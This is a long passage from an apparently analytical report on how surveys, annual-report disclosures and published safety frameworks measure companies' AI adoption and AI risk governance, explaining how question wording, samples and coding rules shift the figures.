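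A list experiment hides individual answers more thoroughly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as that the company has changed its auditor in the past five years, and say only how many are true. The other half also see a fifth: "We have released an AI system without the tests that our policy requires." If the first half average 1.6 and the second half 2.0, about 40% of companies have skipped their tests, although no respondent has admitted it. Political scientists Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared such methods with the official result of a 2011 abortion referendum in Mississippi. Direct questions seriously understated the sensitive vote, and the list experiment came much closer.

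A list experiment gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the 40% in this example would have a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 3 for a direct question. A list experiment also corrects only for respondents' shame about admitting something, so an executive who doesn't know that the tests were skipped will still leave that statement out of the count.

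Only outside evidence addresses both ignorance and wishful reporting. A sponsor with 500 respondents could pick 50 at random and ask them to show, in confidence, the latest test report or the minutes of the committee they mentioned. Fifty is too few to measure precisely how many claims are true, but it would easily distinguish a survey in which 90% are true from one in which half are. Self-reports can be at least that inaccurate. In the 1990s, the Australian doctor James Tibballs asked hospital colleagues how often they washed their hands before touching a patient. Their average estimate was 73%, but observers recorded 9%.

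Some companies would refuse to show anything, and the sponsor should report how many, because refusals are likely to be more common where the document doesn't exist. Announcing the check in advance would discourage exaggeration, but it would also make the sample more biased by discouraging companies with weak controls from answering at all.

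## How the wording of a question moves the answer

A survey can mislead even when respondents know the truth about their company and are willing to tell it, because the result depends on what the question counts. The clearest evidence comes from a US Census Bureau question about AI use. In November 2025 the Bureau changed a few words of the question and left the rest of the survey's design almost unchanged.

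### The Census Bureau's new question

From September 2023 the Bureau's fortnightly business survey asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The new version asks about use "in any of its business functions". A chart in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that reported use had climbed to about 10% of firms under the old question and jumped to 17% as soon as the question changed. Allen puts growth in the year to September 2025 at 3.9 points, so the new wording raised the figure by as much as nearly two years of growth at that pace.

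A plumbing firm that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could have correctly answered "no" in October and "yes" in December without changing anything it did. The Bureau had chosen the narrow phrase to capture significant uses of AI, which Grundy, Breaux and Khatiwoda contrast with simple tasks such as drafting emails.

The change also altered comparisons between kinds of company. By Allen's figures, the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. One likely reason is that the old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, which left out manufacturers that used it only in their offices. Firms with fewer than five employees had some of the highest rates of AI use under the old question, but under the new one their rates are clearly lower than those of firms with 20 or more staff. The old wording therefore partly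 explains why tiny firms had seemed to be ahead of medium-sized ones.

Researchers therefore treat the figures since November 2025 as a new series. Joining it to the old one would suggest that AI use almost tripled, from about 7% in early 2025 to 20% in May 2026, but about seven of those 13 points came from the change in wording. Within the new series, use has grown among firms with at least 20 employees and has not changed significantly among smaller ones.

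This was not a perfect experiment, because the Bureau changed the question for everybody at once instead of giving the new wording to a random half of the sample. It also added many extra AI questions at the same time, which may have prompted people to think of more uses. But real growth can explain little of the jump, since the earlier pace would have added only about 0.15 points a fortnight.

From the extra questions, Bonney and colleagues report that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it in their tasks at 23% of firms. In some companies, staff use AI even though the firm hasn't formally adopted it, so a manager could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

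### The comparison with Europe

Europe's main survey of business technology, which the statistics agency Eurostat coordinates in 32 countries, instead lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and 21% in production. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

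The St. Louis Fed applied this European pattern to the United States. Because 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, it predicted that 34% used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau asked a broader question, 17% of firms reported using AI. Starting from the October 2025 rate of 10% raises the prediction to 45.4% and widens the gap.

Company size does not explain the gap between the European and American figures. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the American figures too makes little difference. The St. Louis Fed suspects the question format, because a list of eight technologies may remind people of uses that a single general question misses. It notes that two more detailed sets of extra Census questions found higher rates than the main question. The more recent set covered 15 business functions, however, and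 the 18% that Bonney and colleagues report from it is only one percentage point above the main question's 17%. A list of technologies may remind people of more uses than a list of functions does.

The prediction may also be too high. If about 10% of American firms met the old definition and 17% met the new one, then roughly 60% of AI users had counted their use as "producing goods or services", against 21% of AI users in the EU. American firms may use AI differently, or they may have interpreted the phrase loosely. A consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot, for example, could count that as producing a service. In that case the 10% already included uses that Europeans would have listed under other headings, and multiplying it would count those uses again. The prediction also relies on the part of the European pattern with the fewest countries, since only Austria and Sweden had a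 higher rate of AI use in production than the American 7%. Asking the same firms both sets of questions could settle the matter.

### What the 88% measures

The most quoted figure on AI use in business comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 1,993 people in June and July 2025, and 88% said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. In the 2026 survey the figure was 89%. The census rate in the summer of 2025 was below 10%.

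McKinsey's surveys have changed the definition of AI adoption three times since 2017. That year, they counted organisations that used AI in a core part of their business or at scale, and 20% qualified. In 2018 they began counting any organisation that had embedded at least one AI capability in its processes or products, and the figure rose to 47%. In 2020 they switched to organisations that had adopted AI in at least one function, and the figure fell from 58% to 50%. Since 2025 they have counted organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. The increase from 20% in 2017 to 88% in 2025 therefore spans four definitions. But "regular use" sounds stricter than "adopted", so the latest change probably doesn't explain the rise from 78% to 88%.

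McKinsey and the Census Bureau now word their questions fairly similarly, so researchers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of who answered.

| Survey | Who the figure covers | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2025 | US firms of all sizes | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, from November 2025 | US firms of all sizes | Any business function | 17% |
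| Census Bureau, up to May 2026 | US firms with at least 250 employees | Any business function | 37% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Firms of senior US executives, each counted once | Any of seven kinds of technology | 69% |
| Singla and colleagues, summer 2025 | 1,993 survey participants | Regular use in at least one of 11 functions | 88% |

Wording explains about seven points of the gap between 10% and 88%. Company size could explain another 20, which is a generous estimate because McKinsey's sample also includes smaller companies. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 595 of the 1,719 participants in the 2026 survey worked at organisations with revenue of a billion dollars or more. About 50 points remain. Industry can't fill that gap either, because very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the sectors that use AI most, have rates of only 50% to 60% in the Census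 survey.

The rest must come mainly from who took part and what they could report. McKinsey's 88% is a share of respondents, so a company with five participants counts five times. A respondent at any level can also truthfully report regular use of AI after seeing one team use it. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI.

Allen attributes much of the gap between the Atlanta Fed's survey and the Census to firm size. As a rough check, if firms of each size used AI at the Census rates, a sample with the Atlanta Fed's mix of sizes would show about 27%, well below the survey's 69%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the Atlanta Fed's list of technologies, which includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. But 46% of its firms used large language models, still above 27%, so the broad list can't be the whole explanation.

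Responses to McKinsey also vary widely with the level of AI use a question covers. In the survey that produced the 88% figure, only 7% of respondents said AI was fully scaled across their organisation, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025).

### Governance terms and four lenders

Questions about governance leave more room for interpretation, starting with the term "AI". The OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms* shows how much official surveys from 2017 to 2021 differed in what they counted as AI. The European survey of 2021 included robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying figures from invoices). A Swedish survey asked about purposes, such as learning more about customers. The bank in the earlier example might regard its loan model as an ordinary statistical formula, say that it doesn't use AI, and never reach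 the questions on governance.

Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey of 418 Australian decision-makers shows how much the governance terms in a question affect the answers, because the same people answered every question in one sitting.

| What the organisation reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one AI standard or guideline in place | 94% |
| Its own AI standards or guidelines in place | 43% |
| Developed best practice guidelines | 36% |
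| Established an AI risk or governance committee | 33% |
| Established clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 25% |
| Implemented specific oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous AI | 23% |

The gap between 94% and 23% can't be explained by the sample or the date. The 94% includes everyone who ticked at least one item on a list of standards, and the most common item, ticked by 46%, was Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles. Even the answers to two questions about guidelines differed by seven points, perhaps because an organisation can have guidelines it didn't develop.

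Surveys by different sponsors add differences in respondents to differences in terms. To isolate the terms, imagine four lenders that all use a model like the bank's:

- The drafting lender has a committee that has met twice to discuss an AI policy, but has written nothing.
- The policy lender has a policy that its board approved, but nobody has the job of carrying it out.
- The testing lender tests its loan model every year and checks approval rates every month under older banking rules. None of its documents mentions AI.
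- The partial lender has a policy, named owners and regular tests for the loan model, but has left its customer chatbot out of all three.

The next table shows how an honest person at each would probably respond to the main terms in five published surveys.

| Term in the survey | Drafting lender | Policy lender | Testing lender | Partial lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Working on" AI governance (IAPP) | Yes | Yes | Probably no | Yes |
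| Formal AI governance policy (EY) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Formal framework for managing AI risk (Gallagher) | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Fully implemented AI governance programme (AuditBoard) | No | Perhaps, if approval feels like completion | No | Yes, if the respondent forgets the chatbot |
| Maturity level three or higher (McKinsey) | No | No | Possibly on risk management, probably not on governance | Possibly |

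McKinsey assigns each company a maturity level based on its answers, so a company can't simply claim level three, but outsiders can't tell exactly what that level requires. In McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, an average score of two means that companies are still introducing practices such as risk indicators and incident response plans.

The testing lender does more for loan applicants than the drafting lender or the policy lender, yet it doesn't give a definite "yes" to any of the five questions. The drafting lender counts towards the IAPP's 77% even though it has changed nothing. Asking for the date of the last test would put the testing lender and the partial lender ahead of the others.

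### Whether adoption is rising or falling

Three surveys repeated within about a year show changes in different directions. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Fifth Quadrant's Australian index fell from 44 to 43. In IBM's study of data breaches, five of six AI governance controls became less common.

In 2026, McKinsey added a fifth dimension to its model, for controls on AI agents, and apparently replaced "operating model" with "governance". McKinsey says that companies lag on agents, so adding them probably held the average down. If the five dimensions had equal weight and the one for agents averaged 2.0, the other four would have had to average almost 2.4 to produce an overall 2.3. The change in the model is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in the average.

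The change in respondents is a more serious problem. The earlier survey covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, working in fields including law, engineering and finance, while the 2026 respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in those areas. Specialists may know of controls that a finance director does not.

The mix of countries may also have changed. In the earlier survey, India scored 2.5 and the United States 2.4. If those two countries made up a fifth of the earlier sample, they would have had to make up nearly three-quarters of the later one for the change in mix alone to raise the average to 2.3. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is unknown.

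The Australian index offers a better test because Fifth Quadrant published the result for each practice. The index covered 38 practices in 2024 and 45 in 2025, when Fifth Quadrant aligned it with a new national safety standard. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports that organisations had adopted 12 practices on average, and the average in 2025 was between 14 and 15. The average rose because the list was longer, and organisations had adopted about a third of the listed practices in both years.

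Thirty-three of the practices appear in both the 2024 and 2025 published results with the same or nearly the same wording. Their average adoption rate was 31% in each year, though some individual rates changed. The share with an AI risk or governance committee rose from 26% to 33%, while the share that told customers, staff and other stakeholders about their use of AI fell from 46% to 41%. Small changes in wording may still matter for single items. In 2024, 29% reported requiring training for developers "in certain settings". In 2025, without that qualifier, 24% reported requiring it.

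The one-point fall in the overall score is also too small to mean much. Even if both samples were random, chance could move the difference by nearly three points in either direction. About a quarter of a point of the fall is explained by the 2025 sample having more organisations with fewer than 100 staff, which tend to score lower. The Australian evidence fits no change better than a decline.

### Five of six controls in IBM's breach study

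The figures showing a decline in controls come from IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches, and the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, collects its data. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the figures for both years.

| Practice among breached organisations | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
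| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| AI governance policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| No AI governance policy | 41% | 35% |

The last three rows come from a separate question. Fewer organisations had a finished policy in 2026, but the share with one either finished or under way rose from 59% to 65%, so IBM could have reported the same answers as progress.

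Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach, and each year's sample consists of different organisations, so the table doesn't show that any company dropped a control. A control could even spread across the economy while becoming rarer among breached companies, if it got better at preventing breaches. For example, if 400 of 1,000 companies have a control and 8% of them suffer a breach, against 10% of the rest, about 35% of breached companies have the control. If a year later 500 companies have a better version and 5% of them suffer a breach, while the rate for the rest stays at 10%, the share among breached companies falls to 33%.

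The base for the individual control figures is also unclear. IBM (2025) gave the 34% for regular audits as a share of organisations that already had an AI governance policy, whereas ComplexDiscovery treats the later 29% as a share of all breached organisations. If the 2025 base was organisations with a policy (about 220 of the 600), the 34% represents only about 75 organisations, or roughly 13% of the whole sample. If IBM used that base in both years, two random samples could differ by about nine points by chance, more than any of the six changes. The samples also aren't random, and the researchers consider them skewed towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

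Some of these distinctions disappear when other writers repeat the results. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) states that 68% of breached organisations "had no AI governance policy at all". The 68% combines the 35% with no policy and the 33% still developing one, so it is nearly double the correct figure.

### How to compare two figures

A reader should check that two percentages come from surveys with the same question, base, kind of respondents and field period before treating the difference between them as a fact about companies.

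A survey question can change from year to year without the change showing on a chart. Until 2025 McKinsey asked how individual uses of AI affected costs and added up the answers for each business function. In 2026 it asked about each function as a whole. The highest share of respondents reporting lower costs in any function fell from 56% to 41%, and Tinkoff and colleagues note the change in method. The two questions can get different answers because one project can cut costs in a function whose total costs don't fall. Governance questions have the same weakness. A company that tests only one of its AI systems can say yes to "Do you test your AI?" but not to "Do you test all your AI systems?"

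A percentage can change because it is calculated from a different group of respondents, even when the question stays the same. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 85% of breached organisations plan to spend more on security and governance. According to ComplexDiscovery, only 456 of the 602 organisations in the original sample answered the follow-up survey, and the 85% applies to the 356 or so that knew about threats from the newest AI models. About 300 organisations said yes, which is half of the original sample. IBM's report charts the 85% beside a figure of 64% from the full sample, as if the two showed the same group before and after.

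Respondents need to match in job, company size and recruitment method. Even with matching questions, Census and McKinsey respondents differ by about 70 percentage points on AI use.

When a survey was conducted matters because AI changes quickly, which changes what the same question covers. In 2024, a bank that said it monitored its AI systems might have meant a loan model and a chatbot. By 2026 it might also have dozens of AI agents, and an honest answer could change from "yes" to "no" even though the bank hadn't stopped monitoring anything. Readers can also mistake an old figure for a new one. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, writing in September 2026, put AI adoption at 78% of organisations, which matches McKinsey's result from July 2024.

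| Reported trend | Same question? | Same base? | Same kind of respondents? | Time between surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census AI use, 17% to 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Five months |
| McKinsey maturity, 2.0 to 2.3 | No, a new dimension | Unclear | No, apparently more specialised | About a year |
| Australian index, 44 to 43 | No, seven more practices | Yes | Nearly, with more small firms | A year |
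| IBM controls, five of six down | Apparently | Unclear | A new sample of breached organisations | A year |

Only the Census trend passes, and it covers AI use, not AI risk management. A reader can sometimes repair a failed comparison by matching individual questions, as with the 33 Australian practices. A changed base or a new kind of respondent is harder to correct for, because sponsors usually don't publish the necessary breakdowns.

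## Regulatory filings and other public disclosures

Surveys of AI risk management depend on what people are willing to tell a pollster. Companies also describe their AI in documents published under their own names, such as annual reports, regulatory filings and website policies. Researchers can count what these documents contain and others can check their counts, which is impossible with an anonymous questionnaire. But the documents, which lawyers usually help prepare, contain only what the company was required to disclose or chose to.

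### What securities law requires

US public companies must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It describes the business and, under "Risk Factors", sets out the most significant risks to the company or its securities, although smaller companies may omit that section. A risk belongs there if it matters to investors. The bank in the earlier example would have to mention its loan model if lawsuits or lost business could seriously hurt the bank, but not merely because the model treats some borrowers unfairly.

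No SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose whether they have an AI policy, a manager responsible for AI or a testing routine. By contrast, the SEC adopted rules in 2023 that require companies to report how they govern and manage cybersecurity risks (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*).

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has found that AI disclosures "remain uneven and inconsistent". According to *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the committee's reasons include the lack of an agreed definition of AI and unclear standards for what is material (important enough to investors to disclose), which lead companies both to overstate and to underreport what they do.

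The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee discussed a draft recommendation on AI disclosure in December 2025. The draft would have companies define AI, report how they use it, and disclose board oversight of it, "if any," according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025), a notice from PLI, a legal education body. Under such a rule, a company that disclosed no board oversight would be telling investors that it had none. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, responded that investors can rely on the current rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. For now, a company's silence about AI oversight doesn't show whether it has any.

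### The cost of a false statement

A false statement in a 10-K can lead to SEC action, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges. The SEC has punished companies for "AI-washing", its term for exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over its claim that a voice system for drive-through orders removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still needed human help.

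An executive who wrongly tells a consultancy that the company tests its AI faces no comparable penalty, so a specific claim in a filing deserves more trust than the same claim in a survey. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. The SEC did not fine Presto, and $400,000 would be trivial for a large company. All three cases concerned what an AI product could do, not whether a company managed its risks.

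The threat of liability affects what companies leave out of their disclosures. If a bank writes that it tests every AI model each year and then misses a test, shareholders can sue over the false statement. If it writes that AI "may expose us to regulatory and reputational harm", it has made no promise, and it can point to the warning if something goes wrong. A careful lawyer would therefore tend to add warnings and remove details of controls, leaving standard wording that could appear in almost any company's report.

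### AI risk in American and British annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-K filings for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The count is reliable, since only two of the 385 matches the researchers checked by hand had nothing to do with AI.

Much of this text concerns threats to the company rather than harms that its AI might cause. In a closer reading of 50 companies' filings, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and five on risks to society, such as fraud and discrimination. A retailer warning that rivals may adopt AI faster counts towards the 43%, although its warning has little to do with AI risk management. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description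 of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. This pattern would be expected if warning about AI is less risky for a company than making claims about it.

Larger companies in Britain must publish a strategic report that describes their principal risks. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Reports published in 2025 mostly cover 2024, so the British and American figures describe roughly the same period, and they differ by only about two percentage points.

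Jaworski and Sutton also graded each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, but gives no detail. A substantive one describes how the risk arises and names a control, a system or a measurable target, such as a budget and deadline for making particular AI systems comply with the law. Of the 643 reports in 2025 that mentioned AI risk, 67 were substantive (10.4% of the 643 and 4.3% of all reports). Most of the others were moderate, and about a tenth were boilerplate.

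Each report received the grade that most of its AI risk passages had earned, so a company that described one control in detail and then mentioned AI risk vaguely three times counted as moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage is therefore at least the 4.3% graded substantive overall, and probably higher. The grading relied on a language model that the researchers had tested on only 474 passages, with one person supplying the reference labels.

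The trend in these disclosures is more informative than the level in any one year. Mentions of AI risk have risen sharply since 2023, but the share of reports mentioning it that are substantive has stayed at about a tenth. If working controls had grown similarly, that share might have risen too. Jaworski and Sutton offer other explanations for the lack of detail, including companies' fear of liability and the hedged style of annual reports, but they can't tell from the text which is right.

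Disclosure also depends on the rules a company faces. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, its lightly regulated market for smaller companies. AIM companies may use less AI, but 30.4% of their reports described using it. So a small company can use AI for years without publicly discussing its risks.

British reports may soon become more useful because, from financial years starting in 2026, the UK's corporate governance code requires boards to declare whether their material internal controls worked effectively. The code doesn't mention AI specifically, but a bank that regards its loan model as material would have to consider whether the controls on it worked, not just whether they existed.

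### What the world's largest companies acknowledge

Besides annual reports, many companies publish AI principles, ethics pages and sustainability reports. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest search of this material. Most of the researchers are in the MIT FutureTech research group. They studied the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

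The team searched each company's website, collected its latest annual report and had AI agents look for anything missing. A language model sorted the 13,999 search results, and a person decided which documents to keep, leaving 539. Software then extracted 7,085 passages that contained any of 165 search terms, and another language model marked which of 24 AI risks each passage acknowledged. A person reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response to it.

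Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Each randomly drawn company has a weight of nine in this estimate, because 100 of them represent the 900 companies outside the top 100. The estimate implies that about 65 of the 100 randomly drawn companies acknowledged no risk, since (32 + 9 × 65)/1,000 = 61.7%.

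Unlike the margin of error EY published for its online poll, this interval has a sound basis, because every company had a known chance of selection and none could refuse to take part. However, it covers only sampling error, not documents the search missed or passages the coders misjudged. Human coders sometimes disagreed about whether a passage acknowledged a risk at all. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72. The language model agreed with the human coders somewhat more than they agreed with each other, scoring between 0.64 and 0.88.

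Of the 200 companies, 186 deployed AI in their products or operations, so low use of AI can't explain the lack of disclosure. The type of business explains some of it. Among the 100 largest companies, those in the information sector acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, while a group made up mainly of mining, construction and manufacturing companies acknowledged 0.6.

Companies also said little about the risks that specialists consider most serious. Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe 272 experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. Discrimination was the most widely acknowledged risk, at 41% of the top 100 companies. None acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. But a supermarket chain has little reason to discuss that in its annual report, and counting against a list of 24 risks makes most companies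 appear to disclose very little. The share of companies that acknowledged no risks is a fairer measure than the average number acknowledged.

In the study, 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some mitigation, meaning an action to reduce AI risk. Since only 68 acknowledged a risk, at least three described mitigations without naming any risk. Even companies that did both rarely linked the two. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each mitigation to a risk but abandoned this because the documents gave too little detail. A reader can learn that a company has an AI committee or trains its staff, but not whether either measure addresses, for example, faults in its loan model.

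The researchers emailed 178 companies to invite corrections to the record, of which 173 received the message and 16 replied. Replies could reveal public documents that the search had missed, but not whether silent companies had private controls, because the study accepted only published documents. The 9% reply rate is also too low to establish how complete the search was.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Some of the research group's other funders were among the companies studied. The main result is unflattering to large companies, so corporate funding is unlikely to explain it.

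Other researchers have found rates close to the 68% for the world's 100 largest companies. In Jaworski and Sutton's data, 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London market, mentioned AI risk in 2025. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) cites an analysis that put the figure for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at 72% in the same year, up from 12% in 2023.

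The figures match partly by chance, because the studies counted different things. The British data include warnings about competitors' AI, which fit none of the 24 risks. Companies also copy one another's wording, so similar figures may partly reflect a shared style. Even so, these figures for very large companies span four percentage points, whereas survey figures on AI governance range from a quarter of companies to nearly all.

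### How researchers treat silence

The largest collection of company disclosures on AI comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation with UNESCO. Its first full results, in their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), cover 2,972 companies. A language model read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire, analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

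Under this method, the model could record a practice only if a document explicitly showed it. It marked partial or ambiguous evidence as "insufficient information" rather than treating the practice as absent. Each percentage is therefore the share of companies with clear public evidence of a practice.

| Practice | Share of the 2,972 companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
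| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource dedicated to AI governance | 31% |
| AI strategy aligned with a formal governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

The figures are lower for specific controls than for broad statements, much as they are in surveys. In disclosures, this may be because companies have more reason to publish some practices than others. A strategy impresses investors, and companies often describe their board committees in annual reports anyway. A register of models is an internal list with no obvious reader outside the company, so the 2.7% figure is very weak evidence of how many companies keep one.

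When a company would benefit from disclosing a practice, its silence is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice. Outside certification against the ISO standard for AI management costs money and helps to win customers, so a certified company will probably mention it. Of the companies that named a framework, 10% cited ISO's AI standards, which is about 39 companies, or 1.3% of the whole dataset. In the Australian survey, about a third of organisations claimed to have the standard in place. Differences in country and AI use between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so most of the Australian claims probably did not refer to a certificate.

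The 13% figure for formal frameworks also needs care, because just over half of the companies it counts cited the EU's AI Act, which is a law and not a voluntary framework like NIST's. Only 12% of them, about 46 companies, cited the NIST framework. The report also gives 28.7% as the share of companies that adhere to at least one framework, but according to its text nearly nine in ten do not, which fits only the 13%.

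Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO selected the 2,972 companies by including more from industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, choosing large companies within each industry, aiming for a split of 60% developed and 40% emerging markets, and adding companies that investors had nominated. Because the sample is not random and consists mostly of large companies, the results can't be generalized to any national economy.

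Writers can easily overlook the coding rule when describing the results. Fowler, who directs the foundation's work on responsible business, wrote that 97% of an earlier batch of 1,000 companies from the same project "failed to consider" the environmental impact of their AI systems. The data show only that those companies published no clear evidence of having considered it. Some may have done so without disclosing it, for example in a procurement meeting. Fowler also reports that 38% of companies in the Americas had published an AI policy, but the article's summary gives this as 38% of US companies.

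### Money managers' filings

US investment advisers file a public registration document, Form ADV, which includes a brochure describing their services and risks to clients. Aldridge and Krawciw, whose paper on AI agents in finance opens with the LinkedIn poll described earlier, also looked at the filings of 100 of the largest US money managers. They found that 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those 75 disclosed a formal governance policy.

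The filings are better evidence than the poll because they are public and advisers are legally responsible for them. But Aldridge and Krawciw report the result in a single sentence, without listing the firms, giving a date or defining what counted as a policy. Form ADV has no question about AI governance, so the other 51 managers may have policies they had no reason to mention. The true share of the 75 with a policy could be anywhere from 32% to 100%.

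The number of advisers counted as AI users depends on who or what classifies their disclosures. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026) examined 1,067 advisers' brochures for statements that the adviser used AI in investment research or decisions. Only 365 contained a relevant sentence. Two language models applied the same rule and disagreed about 118 advisers. The first labelled 47 as AI users that the second did not, and the second labelled 71 that the first did not, so their totals differed by only 24. A total can therefore look stable even when many of the individual labels are wrong, which matters to an investor or regulator interested in a particular firm.

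Surveys and filings give similar estimates of how many of these firms use AI. InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* reports that 80% of firms in a survey by ACA, a compliance consultancy, used AI tools, close to the 75 in 100 from the filings. The match is only approximate because Aldridge and Krawciw's managers are larger and "use" may mean different things in the two sources. The results differ more on oversight. In ACA's survey, 72% of firms said they had increased their AI-related compliance testing over the past year, while only 24 of the 100 managers mentioned a policy in their filings. Firms tell clients about AI partly because a misleading brochure can lead to charges, as it did for Delphia, but they are not obliged to describe their testing.

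### The published promises of AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish far more about risk than most companies do. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted weapons. Six others that had also committed to publishing a framework had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scores the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

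Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. A developer that matched the best published practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

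On this scale, 25% means that a document partly addresses a criterion with limited information, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that a developer does a fifth of what it should. A developer could have excellent controls but a brief framework, or could ignore a good framework. Stelling and colleagues give an example of the latter in xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

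The choice of documents affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 generously.

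A regulator can use these scores to judge what it could hold a developer to. This matters in California, where a 2025 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. As with securities filings, the penalty makes specific promises more believable but also gives developers a reason to avoid making them.

Developers and other companies can also report voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025, and 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round. Saeri and colleagues cite a review that found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. Nobody checks the reports, and the 24 organisations volunteered, so the reports can't be used to estimate an adoption rate. They are useful because each organisation has put its name to a description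 of its practices that a journalist, customer or former employee can later dispute.

A revised version from May 2026 replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and adapts them for developers, application providers and deployers. It still has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which measures address each risk, so an organisation could complete the form without naming any of its own risks. Saeri and colleagues found the same gap in the documents of the largest companies.

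### EY's 98% against the public record

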